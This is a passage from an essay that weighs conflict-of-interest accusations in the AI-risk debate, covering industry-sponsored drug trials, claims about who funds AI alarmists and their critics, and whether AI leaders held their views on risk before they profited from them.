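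People in the experiments were told about a conflict of interest and could not check it, and someone scrolling past a thread about Coxon is in roughly the same position. An accuser can therefore do as much damage by alleging a conflict as by refuting the argument, with less effort. The audience still shouldn't ignore conflicts, because they predict results in at least one field where researchers have tallied them.

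In medicine, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues for the Cochrane Collaboration, pooled 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies with different funders. Studies paid for by the manufacturer reported favorable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as the rest, and reached favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions were also less consistent with their own results. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks such as proper randomization, so the difference must come from something those checks miss. Companies may, for example, compare their drug with a weak alternative or leave disappointing studies unpublished.

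A ratio of 1.27 is much smaller than the gap in the cancer studies that Goldman cites. It also doesn't by itself say how far to discount a sponsored study. Suppose half of all drugs work, and take some invented percentages that are consistent with the Cochrane figure:

| | Independent study | Sponsored study |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable result if the drug works | 70% | 85% |
| Favorable result if it doesn't | 30% | 42% |
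| How strongly a favorable result supports the drug | 2.3 : 1 | 2.0 : 1 |
| How strongly an unfavorable result counts against it | 2.3 : 1 | 3.9 : 1 |

The sponsored studies come out favorable 63.5% of the time and the independent ones 50%, a ratio of 1.27. Here, sponsorship makes a favorable study only slightly less convincing, but it makes an unfavorable one much more convincing, because the sponsor wanted the opposite result. If sponsored studies instead came out favorable for 77% of good drugs and 50% of bad ones, the overall ratio would still be 1.27, but a favorable result would raise the odds that the drug is good by a factor of only about 1.5. How much to discount a favorable sponsored study depends on how often the sponsor can get a good result for a bad drug, which outsiders rarely know.

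All of this applies best to cases that resemble a drug trial, such as a company's safety tests of its own model, where the company designs the test, runs it and decides what to publish. It applies less well to a researcher's opinion about the next ten years, where there are no data to leave unpublished. But comparing a conclusion with the results behind it is useful in both cases.

### The "doomer industrial complex"

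Many people think money explains the whole dispute. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, argued that Americans distrust AI because of a campaign by what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, explains that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want AI strictly regulated or halted. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, among them Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. By her count they have given more than $1 billion, and Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor.

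Funding is concentrated, and a reader who meets ten of these groups should not treat them as ten separate discoveries of the same danger. But donors spent the billion dollars to "study or mitigate" the risk, in Roytburg's summary. Some of it paid for technical research, which nobody would fund only to frighten people. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told her that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. That reply was better in 2025 than it is now, since most Americans in the polls of September 2026 also said they were concerned about human survival. He also said that a risk can't be dismissed because some wealthy people take it seriously, and that point holds up better.

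Sacks offered one piece of evidence that the money had changed minds, a survey in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 gives the same two figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. If a campaign aimed largely at Washington explains American pessimism, something else must explain why the Dutch are more pessimistic. Sacks's claim would have better support if opinion of AI had fallen where the donors spent money and held steady where they didn't.

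His opponents could describe his own position in the same terms, since he invests in technology companies and favors light regulation, but that would be an equally poor answer to him.

### The money behind the backlash

Johnston (2026) makes the opposite accusation in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic. He writes that after Coxon's resignation, dozens of accounts on X began to attack people who warn about AI, calling them a cult, linking them to the "woke left" and looking for weaknesses in their reputations. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine had appeared before, and each spiked right after the resignation and Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing down.

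Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people and groups with a stake. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future (a political group the firm helps fund), the White House, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Johnston thinks the accusation of having been paid for their opinions applies equally to the accusers and their targets.

He has established that industry money supports some of the backlash, but not how much. He looked for accounts that promoted the narrative and then examined their connections. He had no comparable sample of ordinary critics, or of accounts on the alarmists' side, so he can't say whether industry ties are more common in this group than among people who post about AI generally. Weiss-Blatt's map has the same weakness. The spike isn't much evidence of coordination either. When a post reaches 173 million views, its opponents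 will answer it in the same week whether or not anyone organizes them.

Johnston concedes that the groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve skepticism, and that some of their loud critics have no known industry ties, including a few on the left who consider the fears hype. He also has a side, having founded a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies.

The two accusations also assume that AI companies all want the same thing, but money from the industry funds both sides of the dispute. Leading the Future began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

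### What a corporate plot would look like

Alexander divides suspicions about company warnings into three kinds. Executives may exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that only big companies can afford to follow (regulatory capture). He thinks all three are clearly false. They lead to different predictions, so it is better to check them separately.

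Marcus believes a version of the hype story in which the alarmists are sincere but enrich the companies anyway. He writes that whenever they scream that AI will kill us all, investors "toss in billions more". Investment has risen along with the warnings, but so have the companies' revenue and the abilities of their models, and he doesn't try to separate these causes. Even if the warnings do attract investment, that isn't evidence about whether they are true, since a true warning can also benefit a company.

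Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) directly tested the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from more immediate harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI destroying humanity. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which still concerned them more. The experiments did not test whether legislators, who have limited time for AI, neglect one danger when they take up another.

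Regulatory capture is the most plausible of the three, because large companies in other industries have done it. When Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, listeners had good reason to wonder whether licensing would hold back OpenAI's smaller competitors. However, the California law that Anthropic endorsed in September 2025 puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is nearly the reverse of what a company trying to crush startups would have asked for. Each proposal needs its own check, and it is easier to examine a bill's text than its supporters' motives.

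### Did the belief come before the interest?

To show that the companies' fears are sincere, Alexander asks whether people without the companies' interest say the same thing, and whether the accused said it before they had that interest. These two tests would work for almost any accusation about motives.

On the first, Alexander points to AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, and to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. He says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Bengio, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander himself mentions two sentences earlier. Hinton belongs with Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million. These former insiders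 no longer have a salary to protect, but they absorbed the companies' way of thinking, so they are less independent of their old colleagues than an academic would be.

The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and Alexander remarks in passing that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. He implies that LeCun's financial interest influences his view, but this fails Alexander's own second test. LeCun was dismissing fears of a machine takeover many years before he founded that company, although he was already working for Facebook. Anyone who clears Amodei on these grounds has to clear LeCun too, at least partly.

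Amodei passes this test very well. Alexander cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei, who had no job in technology, discussed the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI was founded two years later, and Anthropic more than seven years later. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei told an interviewer that he hoped AI organizations could be made to cooperate on safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money. It is very hard to believe that Amodei invented his fear to sell a product that did not yet exist.

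Altman's case is less clear. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But he was already a technology investor, and by May he was suggesting to Elon Musk that someone other than Google should build it first.

The second test gives a different answer when applied to a different belief. Amodei thought AI was dangerous long before he could profit from it. He came to believe only later that the safest course is for his own company to stay at the front, and that belief suits the company well. He may have been right to change his mind after the plan for cooperation failed. Still, outsiders should examine this belief most carefully, and it is the one Coxon rejected when he resigned. Coxon told Mills that people at Anthropic sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI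 and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

### Sincere people whom money selected

Neither test detects the influence of an interested party that selects people who already hold the views it favors, instead of changing their minds. In a 1996 television interview, the journalist Andrew Marr asked Noam Chomsky how he could know that Marr was censoring himself. Chomsky answered that he was sure Marr believed everything he said, but that Marr would not have his job if he believed something different.

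AI companies can also select people who already share certain views, as the field of AI risk may have done with the tournament's experts. People who had left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic, and it attracts applicants who share their concern, though someone who considers disaster nearly certain may refuse to work there. Those who join will sincerely agree with one another, and most will have held their views before they owned any shares. Selection may also explain Marks's observation that senior people are more concerned. They may know more, but seniority at a young company also depends on how early someone joined, and the earliest recruits were probably the most worried to begin with. Skeptics' workplaces select for shared views too, since a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups is unlikely to hire a partner who wants to ban them.

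Funding then determines which of these sincere people the public hears. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 20 are very worried, 20 are not worried at all and 60 are somewhere in between. Donors pay ten of the very worried to write and give interviews full-time, and companies pay five of the unworried to do the same. Nobody has lied or changed an opinion, and all fifteen would pass both of Alexander's tests. But two-thirds of the researchers the public hears are very worried, compared with a fifth of all 100, and the public hears from none of the 60 in between.

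Funding also determines which research gets done, and outsiders can sometimes see whether it has influenced the results. One of the nine lines of attack Johnston found targeted METR, the group that measures how long a task AI can complete. METR is funded by donations, many of them from people who worry about AI, and its charts of rapid progress are what such donors might expect. But in July 2025 it published the experiment in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower. That result did not help the alarmists' case, and skeptics have quoted it ever since, so it is good evidence that METR publishes what it finds.
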